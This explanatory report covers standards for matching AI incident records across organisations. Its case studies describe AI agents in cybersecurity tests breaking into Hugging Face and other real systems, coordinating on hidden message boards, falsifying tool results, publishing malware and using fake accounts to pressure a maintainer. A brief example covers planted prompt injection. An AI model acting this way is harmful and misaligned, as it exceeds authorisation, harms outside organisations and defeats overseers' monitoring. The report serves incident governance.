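# Shared evidence standards for matching AI incidents across organisations

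## What does it mean to match AI incidents across organisations?

Matching AI incidents means working out whether separate accounts of harm or misbehaviour by AI systems describe the same event, the same cause or the same recurring kind of failure. Several organisations usually stand between the people who train an AI model and the people its mistakes hurt, and each records only what it can see. Aviation and cybersecurity have long had agreed ways to record and compare their own incidents. AI has public incident repositories, an official reporting framework and a few new laws, but they define incidents differently, and their records are rarely compatible.

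Suppose that three deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their own product or work) build assistants on the same model, and the model's developer releases an update that unintentionally makes the model sometimes treat a question about an action as an order to carry it out. A travel agency's assistant buys non-refundable tickets for customers who had only asked the price, and the support team logs an "unauthorised purchase". A clinic's assistant cancels appointments that the receptionist wanted to look up, and the IT department logs a "calendar sync error". An online shop's assistant pays refunds to people who asked about the refund policy, and the finance team, suspecting a scam, opens a fraud case. The agency compensates its customers, the clinic restores a backup and the shop tightens its fraud filter. Each team logged what it saw honestly, but a search for any one of the labels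 would miss the other two incidents, and nobody at the developer hears of more than one complaint.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. This is essentially the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws that protect certain rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD counts near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards. Its experts first gave near misses a separate category, but dropped it because they found no objective way to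 tell how close an event had come to causing harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out the OECD's reporting criteria, keeps the same definitions of incident and hazard.

Other terms describe the system itself. A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone to violate a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the broadest term. The paper defines "vulnerability" and "hazard" in exactly the same words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference it records is that security professionals use the first term and safety engineers use the second. Two databases can therefore file the same defect under different headings because the people who reported it trained in different fields.

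The definition of "incident" varies between fields. In product safety, the EU's medical device law counts any malfunction of a device on the market as an incident, even if it causes no harm. In security, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. Its working definition for attacks covers anything that, without lawful authority, has jeopardised or is about to jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are turning the OECD's reporting criteria into a standard, but their definition now differs from the OECD's. According to Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the draft covers any event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses.

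Suppose a payment assistant reads a web page containing planted instructions and tries to send money to a stranger, but the bank blocks the transfer. For the OECD, this is a hazard. It is an incident under the ISO/IEC draft, and also under the security definition because an attacker interfered with the system. The EU AI Act imposes reporting duties only for serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's definition excludes near misses, so the company would have nothing to report. If each of these bodies kept a register, a search for "incidents" would find the event in two of the four.

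Sean McGregor, whose organisation runs the AI Incident Database, has defended the word "incident" all the same. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), he argued that "accident" leaves out intended harm and that "hazard" and "vulnerability" do not name events. He advised saying whether one means an AI security incident, a safety incident or a misuse incident. That would help, but agreement on the threshold for an incident probably matters less for matching than it seems to. A record that states separately what happened, whether anyone came to harm and whether an attacker was involved will fit any of these definitions later. Lawmakers have less flexibility, because their definitions determine who must report.

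### Who holds which evidence

The ideal evidence is a complete trace, the time-stamped record of an AI system's inputs, outputs, tool calls and actions. In practice, each party has only part of it.

| Party | What it typically holds | What it usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Exact model version, training and change records, model calls and the accounts behind them | What happened outside the model, and the harm |
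| Cloud host | Which hardware and software served a request, routing and fault logs | What the request was for |
| Tool provider (a payment service, say) | The calls it received, the credentials behind them, the errors it returned | The instruction that led to the call |
| Deployer | Its own instructions to the model, the surrounding code, customer complaints | Changes further up the chain, and other deployers' failures |
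| User | What they asked for, the permissions and accounts they granted | Limitations that the developer already knows about |
| Injured third party | The harm, with its time and place | Which AI system was involved, or that there was one |

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the information an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. No single party is sure to have all of it. This information is most divided for agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools such as browsers and bank accounts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the model vendor can see the model calls and the account but nothing the agent does elsewhere. An outsider dealing with the agent can see its behaviour but not the account, so neither party alone can link the behaviour to the account.

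Contracts further limit what each organisation can see. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) takes up the term "accountability horizon", which Cobbe and colleagues used in 2023 for how little a firm can see beyond its own contractual partners. Even partners may see little of each other's operations. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts, reports that confidentiality clauses typically keep developers and deployers from seeing each other's data. As a result, nobody can tell whether a fault began in the base model, in later fine-tuning or in the way a deployer connected the model to other software, and each party can plausibly blame the others. These are practitioners' impressions, not counts of incidents, but they fit the rest of the evidence.

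The organisations closest to the harm may well have the weakest records. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), yet they adapt the model to the settings where people get hurt. Control, like visibility, is divided among the parties. Each can change only the components it manages, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out, so a deployer who spots a fault may be unable to repair it.

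Human reports and infrastructure faults are both easy to overlook in AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained of worse answers, which InfoQ (2025) reported were caused by three separate infrastructure bugs. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, and Anthropic described the result as a confusing mix of reports that pointed to no single cause. Although Anthropic was investigating its own product, its privacy controls limited what its engineers could look at (Willison, 2025).

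The roles in the table are specific to each incident, not fixed for each company. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which codes 1,901 AI incidents by who held which position, has to reassign them case by case. A company that leaks what users typed into its own chatbot counts as both the provider of the system and the deployer of that processing. A journalist testing a product already on the market counts as a deployer. People using a database that stores one fixed role per company will look for evidence in the wrong place.

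### Three kinds of match

A same-event match is a finding that two reports describe one occurrence. For example, a patient may complain to a regulator about a lost appointment, while the clinic has its calendar error on file and the developer still has a record of the model call. Matching the three gives an investigator a single account and prevents the lost appointment from being counted three times. The evidence has to be particular to the occurrence, such as a time, an account, a booking number or an unusual string of text. The protocol in *Who Owns This Agent?* creates such evidence deliberately. An outsider puts distinctive content where the agent will read it, then sends the vendor that content and a narrow time window, and the vendor searches its logs for the matching call.

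A same-cause match is a finding that separate incidents come from one shared source, such as a model version or a tool. The travel agency, the clinic and the shop needed this kind of match. One repair would have ended all three problems, and one warning could have reached deployers the fault had not yet affected. Booking numbers don't help here because the incidents share only a component. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model and system version, partly so that investigators can group incidents from the same system.

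A shared model version suggests that incidents have a common cause but doesn't establish it, because thousands of deployers may run that version and most of their failures will have other causes. An investigator would want to know whether the failures began with the update and whether deployers who stayed on the old version avoided them. Investigators can also establish that incidents share a cause without knowing how it produced them. For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company could tie the behaviour to the update, but could only hypothesise that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have combined badly.

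A same-pattern match is a finding that separate incidents show the same kind of failure without a known shared source. If a rival developer's model also began to mistake questions for orders, there would be no shared fix, but testers would know what to test for and regulators would know that the problem was wider than one product. The evidence for such a match is a description of what the system did and in what circumstances, in terms that two strangers would apply the same way. Coarse terms produce false matches. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from earlier work of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, but a taxonomy (an agreed set of categories) without enough context would group them together. The Claude complaints carried a similar risk because what appeared to be one problem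 had three causes.

The consequences of a mistake also depend on the type of match. A wrong same-event match removes a victim from the count. A wrong same-cause match leads to a supplier being blamed for someone else's fault, and legal action is likely to follow. A wrong same-pattern match mostly wastes researchers' time. It seems reasonable to ask for stronger evidence for the first two.

Keeping the three apart also makes it somewhat less pressing to settle whether a recurring failure, or one model that harms people through many deployments, is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question. The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events", partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one, as Perset and Aranda explain. A register that keeps one record per occurrence and stores matches as links between records can produce either count, but one that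 merges records on arrival can't later recover the separate occurrences.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Matching also depends on where organisations send their accounts of an incident. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people tend to conflate. Information sharing is continuous and runs in many directions among companies, researchers and governments, for collective learning and prevention. Incident reporting follows a specific event, within a set period, and usually runs one way, from a company to an authority that oversees it. Incident response happens in real time once someone has identified an incident, to contain and repair the damage, and the direction of communication depends on the case.

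Incident response, formal reporting and information sharing place different demands on a match. Responders need to know within hours whether another deployer has the same fault, and they can act on a probable same-cause match. An authority that receives formal reports needs to know which ones describe the same event, because otherwise its figures mean little. Patterns are most likely to appear in shared information, because it can include near misses and anomalies that are only partly understood.

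The Frontier Model Forum holds that voluntary sharing generally suits near misses and early warning signs better than mandatory reporting does. If so, a near miss at one company and the incident it foreshadowed at another will be recorded in separate systems, which may have no readers in common. The Forum is an industry body whose members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have an obvious interest in narrow reporting duties, but its concern that too many trivial reports would obscure the serious ones is fair. Others want near misses reported through the mandatory channel. Under either arrangement, someone has to be able to compare records across the two channels.

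### What a standard can fix

An evidence standard is an agreed rule on which facts organisations record about an incident, in what form, and how long they keep them. It can specify four separate things, and a proposal that specifies one often leaves out the rest.

The most familiar kind of shared standard is a common vocabulary. With a common taxonomy, the agency, the clinic and the shop might all have chosen "acted without instruction", but they might still have chosen different labels. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. A shared vocabulary mainly helps with same-pattern matches.

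Records also need common fields. A schema, which lists the fields in a record and the kind of value each may hold, would have required all three deployers to write down which model they were using and when the trouble began. The ISO/IEC draft is a standard of this sort. In May 2026 it had 36 data elements, and publication was planned for October 2027. Garris states explicitly that it does not settle who must report, to whom, or when. Fields also need definitions. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the "end date" in the European Commission's template could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

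Shared identifiers help most with same-event and same-cause matches. A shared identifier is a value, such as a model version or an account name, that appears in two organisations' records and can be compared exactly by a clerk or a program. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a fault they need the model, its version, the channel through which the customer reached it and the location, but most reporting forms have a fixed field only for the model's name. In the case of the three deployers, a search by name alone would have returned every complaint about that model, while the version would have narrowed the search to the days after that Monday. Turri (2026) notes in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that cybersecurity has had unique identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities for years, and suggests linking incident reports to the registers of AI systems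 that some governments keep.

The fourth thing is a set of rules for keeping and exchanging evidence, covering how long each party stores its records, who may ask for them, and on what terms. The other three depend on these rules. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they kept nothing unless the law required it. If the clinic takes six weeks to suspect the model, the developer may have no records left to check, even if the clinic gives the exact version, account and minute.

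## How have organisations matched AI incidents so far?

The best-documented same-event match so far linked an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to a test OpenAI was running on its own models. In July 2026, agents in that test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but did not know whose agents they were, while OpenAI held the agents' traces but had not noticed where the agents had gone. A week after the intrusion ended, the two companies discovered from a few exactly matching values that they were investigating the same event.

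### Two halves of one intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had moved through the company's internal systems over a weekend, carrying out many thousands of actions. The company knew of datasets and credentials that the intruder had reached, and it had a log of more than 17,000 events. It did not know which model the agents used, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both suggestions were wrong, because the agents ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, with some safeguards deliberately switched off for a test. If Hugging Face had filled in a form with a box for "suspected model", its best guess would have misled investigators.

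According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around an internal software repository, which staff traced to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The alert contained nothing that pointed to Hugging Face, and the activity that triggered it was not part of that intrusion. Agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and the company's response began with those attacks. Without that separate activity, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion.

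Responders found the link through a storage provider that OpenAI calls Organization 1. An earlier ExploitGym run had involved a file stored there, which they traced to one user account that agents had been using to store files. They preserved the account's files when they removed them from public view. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face again, this time with evidence to compare. Deleting everything to contain the damage would also have destroyed the evidence for the match. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

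### The values that made the match

In SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI's public account supplies the details that Hugging Face, the victim, could not see. The match between the two companies' accounts is clear only in hindsight. On 19 July, Hugging Face had a description of an unknown agent in its servers, and OpenAI had one of odd behaviour in a test. A reader of both could have suspected a connection but could not have confirmed it. Hugging Face's description would also have fitted incidents that Anthropic was about to find in its own records, so matching on wording alone could easily have picked the wrong developer.

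The credentials were much better evidence, because a credential is typically a long random string and two investigators don't arrive at the same one by chance. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, as part of its response to the intrusion. OpenAI concluded only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident. This caution was justified, because OpenAI's agents had picked up some Hugging Face user credentials from the open internet, where anyone else could have found them too. Hugging Face had also begun replacing credentials as a precaution, beyond those it knew the intruder had taken. A replaced credential is therefore weaker evidence than a log entry showing the intruder using it.

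Hugging Face then reported that the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's software repository had appeared in its investigation. A hostname identifies one of the parties, whereas a matching credential shows that both have come across the same secret. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so some trace of it in Hugging Face's records would have been normal. But this server supplied software packages to agents inside a research environment, and outsiders had little reason to know its name. The hostname would still not have been enough on its own, because an intruder could in principle have planted it to incriminate OpenAI.

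Hugging Face's investigation had also found the Organization 1 account. This is probably the best of the three pieces of evidence, because the account belonged to neither company and each found it separately. The dates also fit, since agents used the account from 9 to 13 July. The account's credential was already public, so a second intruder could have used it too. But for the match to be wrong, an unrelated intruder would have needed the same Hugging Face credentials, the same borrowed account and the name of an internal OpenAI server. Each of these has a different innocent explanation, and it is hard to believe all three at once.

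Nobody outside the two companies could have made this match. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had extracted indicators of compromise (traces that reveal an intruder, such as addresses and file names), but it published none of them. OpenAI still withholds the storage provider's name. According to OpenAI's account of the day, the companies made the comparison directly, without a database, common form or regulator.

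In this incident, the vulnerabilities in the repository software have public identifiers, but the agents' behaviour does not. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, pointed out that JFrog, which makes the software, had listed eight CVE numbers (the catalogue numbers of known vulnerabilities) in its release notes. Any company running the software can look up these numbers and check whether its own version is affected.

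### Reconstructing what happened

After establishing that two reports describe the same event, organisations still have to work out what happened. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters averaging just under three actions each. The actions came from logs that the agents had left on an outside computer they were using as a base. Hugging Face retrieved these logs while stopping the intrusion, then aligned them with its own platform logs. The agents' logs recorded what they had sent, and the platform logs recorded what had arrived and what it did there.

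Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because logs of an attack look much like an attack. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It estimated that AI analysis had cut days of work to hours.

OpenAI's records also included what the agents had written while reasoning about their next step. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, sent three investigators to read them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined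 the attack on Hugging Face, whose summary refers to the intruder only as "the agent".

The reconstructions also differ on motive and dates. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the test was scored. Hugging Face's timeline starts on 9 July, with the earliest actions it could recover, while Wijk and colleagues date the start of the attack to 11 July. These differences are compatible with one event, but a program that required identical motives and start dates would have rejected the match.

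On a smaller scale, the investigators also had to match the message board to the agents' transcripts. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion, a method that tends to find what investigators already know about. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, some overlapping with the first set, chosen by whether the agent had touched the main board. To check how complete the collection was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though gaps within transcripts left them with a bit over 90% of the activity. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

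Agents had falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, so the traces may not be trustworthy. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they acknowledged that they might have missed subtler falsifications. OpenAI, however, wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two statements may be about different copies of the record. If so, anyone who receives a trace as evidence needs to know which copy it is and whether the agent could have written to it.

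Wijk and colleagues report other limits. They had six days on site and left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes did not catch for a while. OpenAI set the dates under review and could remove confidential material, although the investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. Their remit did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents.

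### Warnings inside one company

OpenAI had been collecting related evidence for two months. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token (a kind of credential) to look for a file there. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, along with cases of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software repository as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made the repository unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the repository offline, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the Hugging Face incident began.

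According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. Yet one team had seen such a board in May, and responders had linked one to ExploitGym in June. The June and July alerts involved the same repository and the same test, and no contract or privacy rule separated the people who handled them. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response, and it is centralising its incident response. This seems like the right fix, because the shared identifiers were already in its records and someone needed to look for repeats.

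Not every resemblance should have raised an alarm. Also on 26 May, other agents found six publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository there. The developer, platform and kind of credential were the same as in July, but OpenAI has no evidence of a connection, and the agents were doing unrelated work. Someone matching on those three facts alone would probably have treated two separate events as one.

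### Other organisations search their own records

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July gave other developers something specific to look for, and Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review, identified all three incidents by the second, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. By the time it published on 30 July, it had made contact with two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

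In one of these incidents, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. PyPI had a malicious package, a security company had a break-in, and Anthropic had a transcript in which the model called the events a simulation. No one had connected the three until Anthropic read the transcript.

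The first review, in July, missed a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic explained why in an alignment assessment (an examination of whether its models had behaved as intended) published in September. The AI agents used to search for relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which has since agreed to investigate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

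The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found its own incident differently. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI had run the test 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents had acted a total of 19 times without permission against real people or organisations.

| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation found it | What led to the discovery |
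| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 2026 | 20 July | An alert about a separate episode |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April 2026 onwards | 23–24 July | OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| AISI | July 2026 | 28 July | Unusual data transfers |

These incidents make a reasonable same-pattern match because in each, a model taking a cybersecurity test acted against real systems or people that nobody had authorised it to target. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reached a similar view from published accounts. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, including AISI's, at the same level on its scale for loss of control.

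The causes are harder to match. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. OpenAI's agents had exploited a software vulnerability. An investigator who sorts by test environment will group Anthropic's four incidents together and leave the others out.

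Sorting the incidents by model gives a different group. Claude Mythos 5 published the PyPI package and was also responsible for the worst case at AISI. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured test in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doubts that these rates can be assumed to hold outside the simulation. If they do, the model version is part of the cause but not all of it. Grouping by test environment helps the partner see what to repair, while grouping by model version gives the developer a reason to examine that model's training.

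Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Although the events in the transcripts were the same in both months, a database that had stored only July's explanation would now group these incidents with the wrong ones.

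### When both sides publish

AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which developed the model, each published a separate analysis of AISI's incident. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Nobody disputes that the two analyses concern the same event. Because the disagreement is about models that were not involved in the incident, further matching of the July records would not settle it, though new experiments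 might.

A smaller case shows how much a victim's report gains from knowing who was responsible. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 involving the company Trajectory Labs, during an outside alignment evaluation. Agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and impersonated staff, but they accessed no private data. Epoch AI could establish from its own systems that the probing had occurred and that there had been no data breach. Website logs don't normally show that a visitor is taking part in an alignment evaluation, so Epoch AI presumably learned this from someone involved in the evaluation. Hugging Face had no such information when it published its first account.

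Organisations could also disagree here about what counts as one incident. Epoch AI lists three events, but whoever ran the evaluation might reasonably have logged them as one test that went wrong.

### Incidents without a match

These cases can't show how often matching fails, because an incident that nobody has connected to its source looks like an ordinary break-in or a strange visitor to a website, or goes unnoticed. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July review would not have noticed their incidents if Anthropic had not contacted them.

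A few unmatched cases are public. Transluce, a research organisation, publishes traces of AI agents' activity on the public internet. An October 2026 entry in its *Incident Investigations* describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers across five archives, with "model and operator unknown". Another entry names several models from different developers. The newspaper searches may well be harmless, but they leave Transluce in a similar position to Hugging Face on 16 July, with a good description of the behaviour but no knowledge of who was responsible.

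Sometimes one party knows of a match and keeps it private. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The story became public in September, although OpenAI had apparently known for months. The agents began editing under the name of one of the wiki's administrators on 26 May. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet from its research systems on the same day. The shared date is weak evidence of a connection, because OpenAI runs so many agents at once.

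Many more incidents remain unpublished inside the companies. In late September, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Agent Incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed safeguards or taken unauthorised actions. Many may be trivial, but outsiders cannot tell. For its public collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR found only 24 incidents in public sources with enough detail to include, and it noted that the published material often had too little detail to interpret easily. Companies shared another two incidents anonymously, which protects the companies but makes it very hard for a victim to recognise its own case.

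The successful matches also came from unusually favourable conditions. Hugging Face had detailed logs and the staff to analyse them, and it went public within days. OpenAI and Anthropic searched records of their own tests, which they had reasons to keep. Anthropic generally stores the traces of its benchmark tests, so in August it could still find the January incident. If the same thing had happened in a customer's product, under the 30-day retention default that Ezell and colleagues described, the transcript would probably have been deleted by the end of February.

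## What do existing AI incident repositories record, and can their entries be joined?

People outside the companies involved will probably start with the public repositories when checking whether an AI incident has happened before. Four of these collect their own entries: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies AIID's entries. A patient reader can often recognise the same event in two repositories, but a program will struggle to do so because the repositories share few fields, have no common numbering, and differ in what they count as an entry.

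| Repository | Where entries come from | What one entry stands for | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIID | Public submissions and editors' own searches | An alleged harm or near harm, with the news reports about it | Numbering up to 1618 (July 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions | An incident or controversy involving AI, algorithms or automation | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |
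| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | A cluster of news articles about an incident or hazard | About 19,565 (December 2026) |
| AVID | Public submissions | A flaw, or one report of it | About 40 (September 2024) |
| MIT tracker | AIID | An AIID incident with new labels | 1,600 |

### How entries get in

Anyone can submit an incident to AIID, and its editors review submissions before publishing them. They group all news reports about an event under one numbered incident. The database held 3,545 reports grouped into 721 incidents when Ledford downloaded it in August 2024 (Ledford, 2025, *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*). The editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

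Some of those 148 are much bigger than others. Airport videos supporting the Kosovo politician Albin Kurti and airport videos opposing him have separate numbers. Yet a single number covers an investment scam spread over 15,500 web domains, and another covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Each decision is defensible, but AIID's total is not a count of harms or victims.

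The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes a taxonomy of harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one of technical failures and one from MIT's AI Risk Repository. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had CSET labels when the database held roughly 750, so a search by CSET category would have missed most incidents.

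AIAAIC also reviews public submissions, but its scope is wider. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object to an entry about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI application caused the smog. Their objection seems right under the OECD's definition of an incident, though a repository of controversies has good reason to keep the entry. AIAAIC reserves its harm data for premium members. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) recoded 202 AIAAIC incidents, adding its own categories for their causes, who was responsible and who had disclosed them.

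The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process that selects entries without editors. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles in leading outlets. Software then finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are closest in meaning, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

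That last step automatically matches articles about the same event, every day, using public data. Its weakness is that the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. On 2 December 2026, for example, the monitor listed a new incident about Anthropic's 2025 settlement of $1.5 billion over pirated books. The new coverage apparently concerned a Croatian novelist whose work was among the books.

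The labels also depend on what the articles emphasise. Of the nine entries dated 2 December in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, six are labelled hazards. Five of those six report only warnings, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction. In another hazard entry, a British minister advises people to keep two bank accounts. Its summary mentions an AI-assisted cyberattack that had already disrupted welfare and pension services, but the monitor labelled the entry a hazard because the article was mainly about the advice.

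AVID catalogues flaws under security, ethics and performance. One flaw could have caused dozens of AIID incidents, or none so far, so a join between the two repositories has to allow many incidents per flaw. Linking incidents to a flaw in this way amounts to a same-cause match and requires the same evidence.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Differences between repositories begin with their reporting forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems: four run by AI developers (one each at Anthropic and Google, two at OpenAI); three by the security organisations CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE; Mozilla's 0DIN bounty programme; and those of AIID, AIAAIC, AVID and the OECD. They noted what each form asked for, which answers were required, and whether people typed their answers or chose them from a menu. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

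The shortest form, which OpenAI runs on the Bugcrowd platform, has seven fields, and MITRE's has 53. Longer forms don't always cover more kinds of information. MITRE's 53 fields cover 19 kinds, while the OECD's 29 criteria cover 21. The number of required answers ranges from four on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to between 18 and 20 at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Nine can publish reports, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. AIID, AIAAIC and AVID publish reports but have no process for passing them to others who are affected. CISA and MITRE have such a process but do not publish the reports. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content offers neither publication nor coordination.

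The categories also differ. AIAAIC and the OECD each wrote their own harm taxonomy, and AIID uses Georgetown's. One of OpenAI's two forms sorts reports by harm, and the other sorts them by type of flaw. Mapping one harm taxonomy to another is tedious but possible. Flaw types can't be mapped to harms in the same way, because the same flaw can cause several harms.

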